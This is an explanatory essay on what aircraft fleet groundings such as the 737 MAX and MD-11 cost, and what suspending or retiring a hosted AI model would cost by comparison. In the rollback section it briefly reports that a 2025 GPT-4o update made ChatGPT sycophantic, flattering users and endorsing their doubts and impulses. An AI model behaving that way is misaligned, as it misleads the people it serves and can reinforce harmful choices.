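# What Fleet Groundings Cost, and What It Would Cost to Pull a Widely Used AI Model

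## What a grounding is and which costs count

A grounding is an order or decision that stops every aircraft of a type from flying until engineers have resolved a suspected fault. Regulators and airlines ground a type when the fault may lie in its shared design rather than in one badly repaired aircraft. In the best-known case, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes in under five months. Aircraft that have never had a problem stop flying too, because a clean record is weak evidence against a flaw that appears only in rare conditions.

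Large AI models raise the same problem. A foundation model is a large AI model that many firms build products on. Its maker usually runs it on servers and lets customers send it requests over the internet, so a bank's chatbot and a programmer's coding assistant may both depend on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Copies of one version of a model are identical, whereas aircraft of one type differ in age, repairs and hours flown. A flaw in one copy is therefore in every copy, though it may do harm in one product and not in another.

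Withdrawal means taking a deployed product out of use, temporarily or permanently. It stops harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and whoever decides on it must weigh a flaw that may not exist against losses that begin the same day.

### How an aircraft type stops flying

Regulators usually ground a fleet by issuing an airworthiness directive. SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive* gives the standard definition, which comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation. It defines a directive as a regulatory document that identifies products with an unsafe condition and prescribes either corrective action or limits on further use. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* requires that an unsafe condition exist in one product and be likely to "exist or develop" in others of the same type design before the agency issues a directive. The word "develop"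 covers faults that come with age.

Most directives leave the aircraft flying while owners arrange the repair. Under the standard process described in the FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency publishes a proposed remedy, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. If the repair cannot wait 60 days, the agency may adopt the rule at once and take comments afterwards. For an urgent danger, it sends an emergency directive straight to known owners and operators. According to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, an emergency directive binds only the people who receive it, until the agency publishes the rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

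An emergency directive grounds a fleet when the regulator forbids further flight and no repair is ready. The FAA grounded the MD-11, an old three-engined freighter, this way in November 2025. One had crashed while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, killing at least 14 people, after its left engine and the pylon holding it came off. On 8 November the FAA barred all MD-11s from flying until owners had inspected and corrected them by a method it had approved. Six days later it added the MD-10 and DC-10, which have similar engine mounts, bringing the total to 167 US-registered aircraft. The FAA acted after this one accident, and acknowledged in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) that investigators did not yet know why the engine had come off.

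The FAA can also act without a directive. US law lets its Administrator issue immediately effective orders in a safety emergency, and the agency used that power to ground the 737 MAX in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). The order covered US airlines everywhere and foreign airlines in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again, and owners could seek permits to move empty aircraft for storage or repair. The FAA based the order on similarities between the crashes that raised "the possibility of a shared cause", not on a proven fault. Airlines had 60 days to challenge the order in a federal court of appeals and could lose their operating certificates if they disobeyed it.

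An emergency order lasts until the FAA rescinds or modifies it, but the costs continue after that. The FAA replaced the 737 MAX order with a directive that required corrective work before further flight. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, airlines also had to train pilots and carry out maintenance before returning the aircraft to service.

Airlines can ground aircraft before a regulator orders it. Boeing, which now owns the MD-11 design, recommended on 7 November 2025 that the type's three operators stop flying it while engineers did more analysis. Hubenko (2025), in *UPS, FedEx ground planes after Louisville crash*, reported that UPS and FedEx announced their decision that evening, a day before the FAA's directive. Air Cargo News put the numbers at 27 aircraft for FedEx, 26 for UPS and four for Western Global. UPS could move quickly because it had a fallback,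 the substitute that users turn to after a withdrawal, such as another aircraft type or another AI model. An airline that flew only MD-11s would have had to stop flying. The MD-11 made up about 9 percent of UPS's fleet, and the company told reporters it had contingency plans, according to AVweb's *FAA Grounds the MD-11*.

### How a provider takes a model away

A provider can withdraw a hosted AI model by ceasing to serve it, without inspectors or mechanics. Customers have no copy of the model. Their software sends each request to the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API), and those requests fail once the provider stops serving the model. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was removing Claude Fable 5 for all users (*Statement on the US government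 directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

This power is limited if a maker has published a model's weights for anyone to download, because copies on other people's machines keep running regardless of what the maker decides.

The nearest counterpart to a grounding is a suspension, in which all or most users lose access to a deployed model that may later return. Providers also change or remove models in milder ways, but the cost of those measures is a poor guide to the cost of a suspension.

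Scheduled retirement is permanent, but the provider announces it well ahead. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and names a replacement for each. It told developers on 14 April 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and it shut them off on 15 June. Companies that build on the models then have to warn their own customers. Make, whose platform lets businesses automate routine tasks, told its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still calling those two models would fail after that date. Cloud companies that resell Claude set their own retirement dates, so a model can become unavailable at different times on different platforms.

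OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives at least six months' notice before retiring its generally available models and at least three for specialized variants, but it may retire preview versions with as little as two weeks' notice. It reserves the right to move faster for "safety or compliance concerns". Customers are supposed to use the time to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare answers, speed and price before moving live traffic. That work is part of the switching cost, the one-off cost of moving to a fallback, which includes rewriting, retesting and retraining. Notice periods of two to six months are a rough guide to how long providers think the move takes, although they are partly a commercial courtesy. After a suspension, customers must do the same work in days, while their own product is broken.

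A rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users had some version of GPT-4o throughout.

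Aviation has a close parallel. In late 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down without any command from its pilots, and Airbus identified a malfunction in one version of a flight-control computer as a possible contributing factor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required airlines to replace that version, L104, with the L103+ version or modify the unit to match before the aircraft's next flight, and it kept that requirement in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). On paper this was about as strict as the MD-11 directive, and it covered around 6,000 aircraft, but ch-aviation reported that the A320 family was not grounded. Newer aircraft essentially needed only a recent software update reversed, which took a few hours at most, while older ones needed new hardware. Because the A320 airlines had a safe earlier version to go back to, they faced a weekend of disruption rather than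 a long stoppage like the MD-11 operators'.

A provider can also restrict a single feature and leave the model running. OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. In May 2026 it barred organizations that had never used the service, and in January 2027 it will stop existing customers from starting new jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, so the closure affects only customers who wanted to train new ones.

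A pause on new releases is not a withdrawal, because existing users keep the models they have. Anthropic announced such a pause in November 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Those costs are delayed or lost sales, and no customer has to rebuild anything.

### Which losses to count

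Official estimates of what a safety order costs tend to be narrow. In the MD-11 directive, the FAA considered only inspection and corrective work, and it had no definitive data for pricing even those. Owners have long objected to such estimates. In 2014 the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), a US lobby group, fought a proposed directive on engine cylinders that the FAA had originally priced at $82.6 million for 6,000 aircraft. It urged owners to tell the agency about downtime, lost business and the need for replacement aircraft. AOPA had an interest in a large total, but these are real losses to the people who bear them. Some are also gains to somebody else, which makes the total difficult to calculate.

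An invented example shows how to add up the costs. A regulator grounds one aircraft type for three months. The only airline that flies it loses $15 million of profit. The manufacturer pays that airline $10 million in compensation. Rival airlines pick up some of the stranded passengers and earn an extra $6 million.

| Party | Effect of the grounding ($m) | Compensation ($m) | Net ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
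| Maker | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Airline | −15 | +10 | −5 |
| Rival airlines | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| All three together | −9 | 0 | −9 |

The direct cost, here $10 million, is the money the maker books or pays because of the withdrawal, such as compensation and extra production cost. The compensation is also a transfer, a payment that moves a loss from one party to another without adding to the total, so its column sums to zero. The social cost is the loss to everyone together after transfers cancel out, and among these three firms it is $9 million. Adding the maker's $10 million to the airline's $15 million to get a $25 million grounding counts most of the same loss twice. This mistake is easy to make from press coverage because each company publishes its own figure.

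Direct cost and social cost are close in this example only because of the numbers chosen. The maker's direct cost would have been zero if it had paid nothing and $15 million if it had compensated the airline in full. The social cost would have been $9 million in either case.

The rivals' $6 million offsets some of the loss because many passengers still flew, though it is not strictly a transfer, since the airline paid the rivals nothing. The table omits the passengers' own losses. If higher fares, delays and abandoned trips cost them $4 million, the social cost rises to $13 million. Part of the rivals' gain came from those higher fares, so an estimate that includes the rivals' gain but not the passengers' losses understates the cost of the grounding.

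A grounding therefore affects each party's finances differently. The maker faces a cost of $10 million, and the airline faces $5 million if it is sure of its compensation. The rivals stand to profit. Only a regulator that considers everyone has reason to care about the $13 million.

Lost sales are usually much larger than lost profit. Suppose the airline sold $50 million less in tickets during the three months, spent $37 million less on fuel, landing fees and other running costs, and spent $2 million training crews for a leased substitute. Subtracting the $37 million from the $50 million and adding the $2 million gives the $15 million of lost profit. A headline about $50 million in lost revenue would be accurate, but it would overstate the airline's loss more than threefold. The $2 million is the airline's switching cost. Unlike the compensation, it does not cancel out, because the training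 used instructors' and pilots' time that could have gone to something else. A firm that moves to a fallback and later moves back may pay switching costs twice.

The maker's loss depends largely on whether a sale is cancelled or only delayed. An airline that takes delivery a year late still pays for the aircraft. If it cancels and buys from a competitor, the maker loses the sale, but the competitor's extra profit offsets part of that loss in the social total. An AI provider can limit its losses by moving customers of a suspended model to another of its own models within the hour, which few aircraft makers can do.

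All of these figures depend on the baseline used to measure the loss. The airline in the example expected to earn $40 million in those three months and earned $25 million before compensation, so it lost $15 million relative to its forecast. If it had earned $36 million in the same months a year earlier, its loss relative to that year would be $11 million. The forecast is the better baseline if it was made honestly, because the question is what the grounding changed, but the airline claiming compensation often wrote the forecast itself.

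If the flaw is real, the maker must pay to fix it whether or not the fleet is grounded. The maker's accounts will list the repair bill as a direct cost of the episode, but the grounding did not cause it. The grounding also did not cause the loss of passengers who would have avoided the type anyway after a crash. A real flaw might also have caused another accident if the fleet had kept flying, and avoiding that risk offsets some of the grounding's cost. If the suspected flaw turns out not to exist, none of these deductions apply, and the whole loss is a cost of the precaution.

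## What the 737 MAX grounding cost Boeing, airlines and suppliers

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020, a little over 20 months. Brazil cleared it to fly again in the last quarter of 2020, and Canada and the European Union followed early in 2021, according to Boeing. China, where 97 of the aircraft were in service, had grounded it two days before the FAA did. Flights there resumed only in January 2023, with a handful by China Southern, according to Leeham News' *Boeing reports 4Q, full year loss but financial progress continues* (2023).

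About 400 MAX aircraft were flying when the authorities grounded them, and more than 4,000 others were in production or on order, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024). Most of Boeing's costs came from the second group, because airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery and deliveries stopped. Boeing kept building 42 MAX jets a month until it halted production in January 2020. It restarted slowly in May and ended the year with about 425 finished MAX jets undelivered. Deliveries of all 737 versions fell from 580 in 2018 to 127 in 2019 and 43 in 2020. Boeing's commercial aircraft division earned an operating profit of $7.8 billion in 2018 and lost $6.7 billion in 2019, before the pandemic reduced air travel.

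### Boeing's $20 billion

The usual estimate of about $20 billion is the sum of three items from Boeing's accounts: $8.6 billion in compensation to customers, $5 billion in abnormal production cost and $6.3 billion in higher programme cost. Chris Isidore of CNN listed them in November 2020, in the week the FAA lifted its grounding order. His report, which Aviacionaldia credits to him, ran in the Hartford Business Journal as *Boeing's 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever*.

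The compensation line is what Boeing expected to give airlines for parked aircraft and late deliveries. Boeing (2019) announced the first charge, $5.6 billion before tax and $4.9 billion after, on 18 July 2019, four months into the grounding. The company deducted the whole amount from its revenue at once, as it would a price cut, although it expected to compensate airlines over several years and partly in forms other than cash. In January 2020 Boeing (2020) added another $2.6 billion. After $500 million from insurers, the charges for 2019 came to $8.26 billion. A further $498 million during 2020 brought the total to $8.76 billion, which is why a later tally, ABC 17 News' *The 737 Max crisis costs continues to climb*, has nearly $9 billion where Isidore had $8.6 billion.

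The $6.3 billion of higher programme cost is an increase in the estimated cost of building a large block of 737s. Boeing uses the average cost across the block, rather than the cost of each particular aircraft, to work out the profit on each one it delivers. At the end of 2019 the block contained 10,400 aircraft, and Boeing had delivered about 7,400 of them. The increase therefore cut the expected profit on the remaining 3,000 by roughly $2 million each, on a jet that typically sold for about $55 million.

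The loss reaches Boeing's accounts slowly, as it delivers the aircraft, and no cash left the company on the day it revised that estimate. KUOW's *Boeing MAX crisis will cost $5.6 billion in second quarter* reported that the 737 became less profitable at the time and for years afterwards. Boeing added $1.7 billion to the programme's cost in the second quarter of 2019, mostly because it had slowed production, and $2.6 billion in the fourth. That leaves about $2 billion for the other two quarters.

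Abnormal production cost is the cost of running the factory while the line was stopped or far below its normal rate. Boeing normally adds the cost of building aircraft to its inventory and counts it as an expense only when it sells them, but it had to expense this cost immediately. The company put the total at about $4 billion in January 2020 and later at about $5 billion. It expensed $2,567 million in 2020, with $797 million in the first quarter, $712 million in the second, about $590 million in the third (calculated from the other figures) and $468 million in the fourth.

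These quarterly charges are easy to double count, because each one made headlines as a new loss. The Daily World's *Boeing suffers huge $11.9 billion loss in 2020* explained that the $468 million was part of Boeing's earlier estimate, not an addition to it. The charges continued after the aircraft returned to service. By 2022 they had shrunk to $188 million on the 737, according to AirInsight, so up to $2.2 billion would have been charged in 2021 if the $5 billion estimate held.

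The two production costs together come to more than $11 billion, over half of the total, because Boeing kept paying for a factory and a workforce that had almost nothing to deliver. An AI provider that suspends a model has no assembly line to slow down, and it can usually use the freed computers for its other models. The compensation cost is therefore more useful for comparisons with AI.

Boeing also recorded $328 million in 2019 and $416 million in 2020 for storing aircraft, writing down inventory, training pilots and updating software, according to its note on the grounding. Storage is clearly a cost of the grounding, but much of the spending on training and software was a cost of the repair rather than the grounding.

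Isidore's list leaves out interest. Boeing borrowed at about 5 percent to keep building aircraft it could not deliver, and Chris Denicolo, a credit analyst at Standard & Poor's, thought the interest might reach $3 billion or $4 billion. The company's debt rose from $13.8 billion to $27.3 billion during 2019, and its interest expense rose from $475 million to $722 million. The parked jets were not the only reason to borrow, because Boeing also declared a higher dividend than in 2018. Interest expense reached $2.2 billion in 2020, but by then the pandemic had hurt the rest of the business too, and nobody outside the company can say how much of that year's borrowing the MAX caused.

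### How the estimate grew

In mid-2019, Boeing's charges and cost revisions implied that the grounding would cost it around $8 billion. By the end of January 2020, costs for 2019 alone had reached $14.6 billion and Boeing expected another $4 billion, according to the press report *Boeing swings to annual loss as 737 max*. CBS News' *Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997 as 737 Max costs rise* put the total at $18.6 billion, more than double the estimate six months earlier.

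When Boeing calculated its July figure, it assumed that the MAX would fly again in the last quarter of 2019, after a grounding of seven to nine months. In November it was still talking about deliveries in December 2019. Its customers were more cautious. Naked Capitalism's *Boeing Halts 737 Max Production to Reduce Cash Burn* reports that Southwest had taken the MAX out of its schedules until March 2020 and that American had just pushed its date back to April. Deliveries resumed in December 2020.

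Some analysts thought the January 2020 charges were still too low. Fortune (2020) reported that investors had expected the new chief executive, David Calhoun, to include every conceivable loss in his first results. The estimated cost rose again, but only to about $20 billion by November, although the aircraft stayed grounded for most of that year.

This is partly because the pandemic also contributed to Boeing's costs. The slower restart raised the expected abnormal production cost, but Boeing offset the increase by cutting jobs and by lowering the production rate it treated as normal, since airlines now wanted fewer aircraft. The lower normal rate meant that less of the cost of an idle factory counted as abnormal, though the cost itself was the same.

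The compensation estimate may have changed in a similar way. Boeing raised it by $551 million in the second quarter of 2020 but by only $498 million over the whole year, so revisions in the other quarters must have lowered it by a net $53 million. An airline with most of its fleet parked loses little when its MAX jets are parked too, which would have weakened its claims. Boeing did not give this as its reason.

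### The $60 billion in lost orders

The $20 billion figure often appears alongside an estimate of more than $60 billion in indirect costs, which most likely comes from the same CNN report. Isidore counted 448 MAX orders that customers had cancelled in 2020 and another 782 that Boeing had removed from its backlog, the list of orders it expects to fill. At about $55 million per aircraft, those 1,230 orders were worth as much as $67 billion, which he presented as a worst case for lost revenue. He also compared the figure with BP's $68 billion bill for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which probably helped it spread without the caveat that it was a worst case.

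The $67 billion is lost revenue, not lost profit. Boeing's commercial division had an operating margin of 13.6 percent in 2018, the last year before the grounding, and at that margin $67 billion of sales would have produced about $9 billion of profit. The lost profit could be larger, because some of Boeing's factory and overhead costs continue even when it loses a sale, and the 737 may have had a higher margin than the division's average, but it would still be far below $67 billion.

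Many of the orders were also not lost. Accounting rules require a company to remove an order from its backlog when it can no longer be confident that the customer will complete the purchase, though the customer may still do so. Of the $89 billion that Boeing removed from its commercial backlog in 2020 for doubtful and cancelled orders, $54 billion was for doubtful ones, including orders for the 777X, a larger aircraft that regulators had not yet approved.

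The pandemic's effect is the hardest to separate from the grounding's. Airlines had stopped needing new aircraft because passenger traffic in 2020 was on course to fall by more than 60 percent. But Isidore found 448 cancellations for the MAX and nine for all of Boeing's other models combined. The pandemic gave airlines a reason to cancel, and the long delay caused by the grounding freed MAX customers from the fee they would normally owe. Neither would have had the same effect alone, so any percentage split between the two would be arbitrary.

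Orders in 2019, before the pandemic, give some idea of the grounding's effect on its own. Customers cancelled 183 MAX orders that year and placed only 47, a net loss of 136, after a net gain of more than 600 the year before. The net loss is about a ninth of the 1,230 orders in the worst case, but it doesn't include new orders that Boeing failed to win.

Buyers later returned. The MAX lost a net 529 orders in 2020, then gained 375 in 2021, 561 in 2022 and 883 in 2023. Isidore's sources had expected Boeing to sell the aircraft eventually, but at a steep discount and in some cases to the airlines that had cancelled. One anonymous industry expert suggested discounts of as much as $20 million per jet, or about $25 billion in total. Boeing does not comment on its prices, so this estimate cannot be checked and should carry little weight.

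Any such discounts would be transfers from Boeing to the airlines. Adding $25 billion of discounts to $67 billion of lost revenue would count the same aircraft as both sold at a discount and never sold.

Boeing acknowledged in its 2020 annual report that the grounding had significantly reduced its share of single-aisle deliveries, but it did not give a dollar figure for that loss.

### The January 2021 settlement and later legal costs

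On 6 January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion to settle a criminal case. The US Justice Department had charged it with conspiring to defraud the United States, over the conduct of two of its pilots while the FAA was evaluating the MAX. Most of this sum was already included in the $20 billion, though press reports often add it on top.

The settlement had three parts. Boeing paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, set aside $500 million for the families of the 346 people killed, and promised $1.77 billion to its airline customers for the harm the grounding had done them. Boeing stated in its annual report that it had included the $1.77 billion in amounts it had earlier reserved for MAX customers, and that part of the money had already gone out. Only $743.6 million was a new expense. A total that adds the full $2.51 billion to the compensation line counts $1.77 billion twice. (The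 spending on storage, training and software over the two years happens to come to $744 million as well. It is a different item.)

The penalty, the families' money and the civil claims are costs of the crashes and of Boeing's conduct before them, not of the grounding. The families of the first 11 victims to settle received at least $1.2 million each, and the Hartford Business Journal expected the total to pass $500 million. Boeing told investors that it could not estimate its losses beyond what insurance covered.

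Boeing's legal costs continued for years. In September 2022 it agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the MAX's safety. After a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in January 2024, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement and reopened the criminal case. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing committed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, made up of another $243.6 million in fines, about $445 million for the families and $455 million for compliance and safety work. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the criminal charge that November.

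Together with the new money in the 2021 settlement, these agreements total about $2.1 billion, excluding civil claims. That is about a tenth of the costs Boeing attributed to the grounding. By far the company's largest expense came from the idle aircraft, and it would have faced much of that expense even without a prosecution.

### What airlines lost and what Boeing gave them

Airlines cut their summer schedules in 2019 and later canceled thousands of flights because they had lost both the jets they were flying and the ones they had expected to receive. Boeing's compensation figure is a poor measure of the airlines' costs because it is based on what Boeing expected to concede in negotiations.

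A few airlines published their own estimates. Southwest had 34 MAX jets when the grounding began, the most of any US airline, and estimated that the grounding reduced its 2019 operating income by $828 million. American, which had 24, estimated a reduction of about $540 million in its pre-tax income that year. Both figures measure lost profit, and both airlines were negotiating for compensation at the time.

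The two airlines together lost about $24 million for each MAX they had parked. If the other operators had lost at the same rate, the worldwide loss in 2019 would have been roughly $9 billion for 400 aircraft. This estimate is crude. US airlines tend to earn more per aircraft than airlines elsewhere, which pushes it too high, but it also leaves out January and February 2020, when airlines were still flying fewer seats than they wanted to. After that, the pandemic cut demand so far that most MAX jets would have been parked anyway.

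Boeing set aside about $9.3 billion in total to compensate airlines, before insurance recoveries. On these numbers, that may have covered most of their losses, but the loss estimate is too rough for the close match to be reliable. Compensation also differed between airlines, since one with a large order still to come had more to bargain with than one that wanted to cancel. Most settlements were confidential. Southwest announced in December 2019 that Boeing would compensate it for part of its losses, but did not give the amount.

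Airlines also waited for the money. By the end of 2020, 21 months after the grounding began, Boeing had handed over about 40 percent of the total. The liability table in Boeing's *Liabilities, Commitments, and Contingencies* records $1.24 billion of payments to customers in 2019 and $2.19 billion in 2020, plus about $0.3 billion in concessions and benefits in kind.

Boeing planned to provide about $2.3 billion of the remaining $5.5 billion by reducing what airlines paid when they collected new aircraft, $0.6 billion in cash and $0.1 billion in other concessions. It had yet to agree the form of the last $2.5 billion with its customers. In its report for 2021, Boeing still listed concessions to MAX customers among the reasons its operations consumed cash.

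Paying compensation as discounts on future aircraft made sense for Boeing because it conserved cash and gave customers a reason to keep their orders. For an airline in 2020, a discount was much less useful than money, and it was worth nothing if the airline no longer wanted the aircraft. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, expected the industry to lose $118 billion that year. So even a provision that matched the airlines' losses on paper left them bearing the cost when they could least afford it.

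Passengers received none of this money unless an airline passed it on. They had cancelled trips, worse connections and higher fares where fewer seats pushed up prices. No published total for these losses is as reliable as the companies' figures, and one can't be calculated from Boeing's accounts.

### Suppliers, jobs and US output

Boeing protected its suppliers for most of 2019 by continuing to build the MAX. Boeing's workforce grew from 153,000 at the end of 2018 to 161,100 at the end of 2019. The damage spread once the company stopped production of the plane in January 2020.

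Spirit AeroSystems, which built the 737's fuselage in Wichita, Kansas, was the most exposed supplier, with more than half of its revenue coming from the MAX. On 10 January 2020 it announced that it would lay off about 2,800 people there because of the production halt. The pandemic reached the aircraft industry about two months later, so both the halt and the pandemic contributed to the fall in Spirit's revenue from $7.9 billion in 2019 to $3.4 billion in 2020. Boeing recorded severance costs for about 26,000 employees in 2020, but those job cuts came later, when it was shrinking several aircraft programmes, and do not count as a cost of the grounding.

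A supplier's loss overlaps with Boeing's. When Boeing pays more per fuselage to keep a supplier in business, its programme cost rises and the supplier's loss falls by the same amount. Wages lost in Wichita are a further cost that doesn't appear in Boeing's filings. Those losses last until the workers find other jobs, which was difficult in early 2020.

At 42 aircraft a month and $55 million each, MAX production was worth about $28 billion a year, or 0.13 percent of a $21 trillion economy. That figure already includes the parts Boeing buys from its suppliers, some of which come from abroad and so don't count as US output. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin suggested in January 2020 that Boeing's troubles could take as much as half a percentage point off US growth that year, which looks too high.

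Half a point makes more sense as the effect on a single quarter's growth. US statisticians quote quarterly growth at an annual rate, which multiplies a change within the quarter by about four. If a stopped production line cuts output by 0.13 percent in one quarter, growth for that quarter comes out about half a point lower. Growth in later quarters is unaffected while the line stays shut, and it gets a similar boost when the line reopens.

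The timing also shows that gross domestic product is a poor measure of what a grounding costs. National accounts include an aircraft when a factory builds it, even if it is then parked in Washington state. For ten months the grounding was expensive for nearly everyone involved but hardly affected output. Output fell in January 2020, when Boeing stopped building aircraft it could not sell. Within weeks the pandemic's effect on output was so much larger that nobody could separate the MAX's share in the data.

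### Who bore the cost

The table collects these figures in billions of dollars, with losses shown as negative numbers. Boeing's own $12.0 billion is the sum of higher programme cost, abnormal production cost, and storage, training and related expenses. The table excludes fines and payments to victims' families.

| Party | Effect of the grounding | Compensation | Net | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
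| Boeing | −12.0 | −8.8 | −20.8 | Boeing's accounts to the end of 2020, including expected later costs |
| Boeing's insurers | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Boeing's accounts |
| Airlines with MAX jets | about −9 | +9.3 | about 0 | Extrapolated from Southwest and American, 2019 only |
| Suppliers and their workers | loss | some support inside Boeing's costs | loss | No reliable total |
| Passengers | loss | 0 | loss | No reliable total |
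| Airbus and rival airlines | gain | 0 | gain | No reliable total |
| Sum of the measured items | about −21 | 0 | about −21 | |

The total cost is almost the same as Boeing's own $20.8 billion bill, because in this estimate the compensation happened to match the airlines' $9 billion loss. Adding the two figures would count the compensation twice.

Rivals' gains reduce the $21 billion. If competitors had gained everything that the MAX's operators lost, only Boeing's $12 billion would remain. Interest adds $3 billion or $4 billion, on Denicolo's estimate. A social cost of between $12 billion and $25 billion for Boeing and the airlines together is therefore reasonable, not counting losses to passengers, suppliers or laid-off workers.

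The true cost could be below even the lower figure. That figure includes about $5 billion in abnormal production costs, nearly all of which Boeing incurred after the pandemic began, when it would have had to slow production anyway. The range also doesn't subtract the cost of a third crash that the grounding may have prevented.

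## What other fleet groundings cost

No other modern grounding has cost close to the roughly $20 billion that Boeing attributed to the 737 MAX. Some lasted a few weeks and one ended an aircraft type's airline service, so their totals are hard to compare. The loss per parked aircraft per day is easier to compare. The MAX grounding cost Southwest and American a combined total of about $1.37 billion in 2019, when they had 58 of the jets parked for 294 days. That works out to about $80,000 per aircraft per day, which is somewhat too high because part of the loss came from new jets that Boeing had not delivered.

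### The Comet, 1954

The British de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Two Comets broke up in the air off Italy in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. The state airline BOAC stopped flying Comets after the first crash and returned them to service in March, with modifications aimed at several possible causes. The second crash came 16 days later. BOAC grounded its Comets again, and the British government withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness, when fewer than 20 of the aircraft were left.

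Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate thousands of flights, until the cabin split. The cause was metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. De Havilland could not fix it with a quick repair, so it designed a stronger aircraft, the Comet 4, which BOAC began flying in October 1958, four and a half years after the second crash. Pan American started flying Boeing's rival 707 across the Atlantic the same month.

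No cost figure for the Comet can sensibly be compared with the modern ones. De Havilland lost its lead in jet airliners, but most of that loss came from the design, because the aircraft had a real flaw and needed a new cabin whether or not anyone grounded it.

### The DC-10, 1979

An engine and its pylon tore off an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago on 25 May 1979, and the crash killed 273 people. The FAA grounded the 138 DC-10s on the US register for 37 days, from 6 June to 13 July. European airlines resumed DC-10 flights some weeks earlier.

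That December, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that American's mechanics had cracked the pylon during maintenance. To save time, they had been using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon in one piece. The FAA required inspections and ended that procedure, though the NTSB also criticized parts of the design.

Much of the evidence on what the episode cost comes from economists who studied the share price of the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. They used an event study, which estimates how much of a price movement is due to a piece of news. The researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the stock market, using data from before the event. The abnormal return on a given day is then

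abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where α is the share's usual drift and β is its usual sensitivity to the market. Suppose β is 1.2, α is zero, the market falls 1 percent and the share falls 6 percent. The market explains a fall of 1.2 percent, and the other 4.8 percent is abnormal. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $48 million. (These numbers are invented.) Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the total loss that the researcher attributes to the event.

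Andrew Chalk's *Market Forces and Aircraft Safety* (1986) applied this method to the Chicago crash and found that McDonnell Douglas lost significantly more value than market movements explained. Chalk took this as evidence that investors punish the maker of an unsafe aircraft, which would give manufacturers a reason to build safe ones even without a regulator. Gordon Karels extended Chalk's analysis in the same journal in 1989.

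The cost of the grounding is hard to isolate because it came only 12 days after the crash. In between, the FAA ordered inspections and mechanics found damage on other aircraft. Each piece of news changed what investors expected next, so any fall in the share price in the days after the crash may already have reflected the chance of a grounding. The share price also reflected expected lawsuits, repair bills and lost orders, as well as news about the company's large military business.

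The fall in McDonnell Douglas's share price would not equal the social cost of the grounding, even if it were measured perfectly. Some of the orders the company lost would have gone to Lockheed or Boeing. Investors in June 1979 were also pricing in a suspected design flaw, six months before the NTSB put most of the blame on maintenance.

In *After the Crash* (1983), Arnold Barnett and Anthony Lofaso found little sign that travelers avoided the DC-10 once it was back in service. If passengers return as soon as the plane does, an airline's loss is mostly confined to the weeks the plane is grounded.

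Their result is also limited because traffic data do not show how many people would have preferred another aircraft. Many travelers in 1979 probably did not know which type they had booked, and an airline worried about empty seats could change its fares or schedules. Congress had deregulated US air fares only the year before, and fuel prices were rising steeply, so a small loss of passengers would have been hard to detect.

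### The 787, 2013

Batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s in January 2013, one parked in Boston and one in flight over Japan. Japan's two large airlines stopped flying the type, and the FAA grounded it on 16 January. Airlines had only 50 of them. Boeing never established why the batteries had failed. It redesigned the battery, enclosed it in a steel box and added a vent to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft, and the FAA approved the changes in April. The 787s returned to passenger service after about 100 days on the ground.

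United, then the only US airline with 787s, had six and estimated that their grounding cost it about $11 million in the first quarter of 2013, or roughly $24,000 per aircraft per day. Boeing did not publish a separate figure for the grounding. It kept production going throughout, held back deliveries until the repair was ready, and left its profit forecast for the year unchanged.

### The 737 MAX 9, 2024

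On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Airlines could check the other aircraft for the same mistake without waiting for a new part, and the FAA approved an inspection method on 24 January. Alaska flew its first repaired aircraft two days later, 20 days after the grounding.

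The three published costs come out remarkably close:

| Company | Aircraft | Published cost ($m) | Per aircraft per day ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 65 | about 160 | 123,000 |
| United | 79 | about 200 | 127,000 |
| Boeing, for all customers | 171 | 443 | 130,000 |

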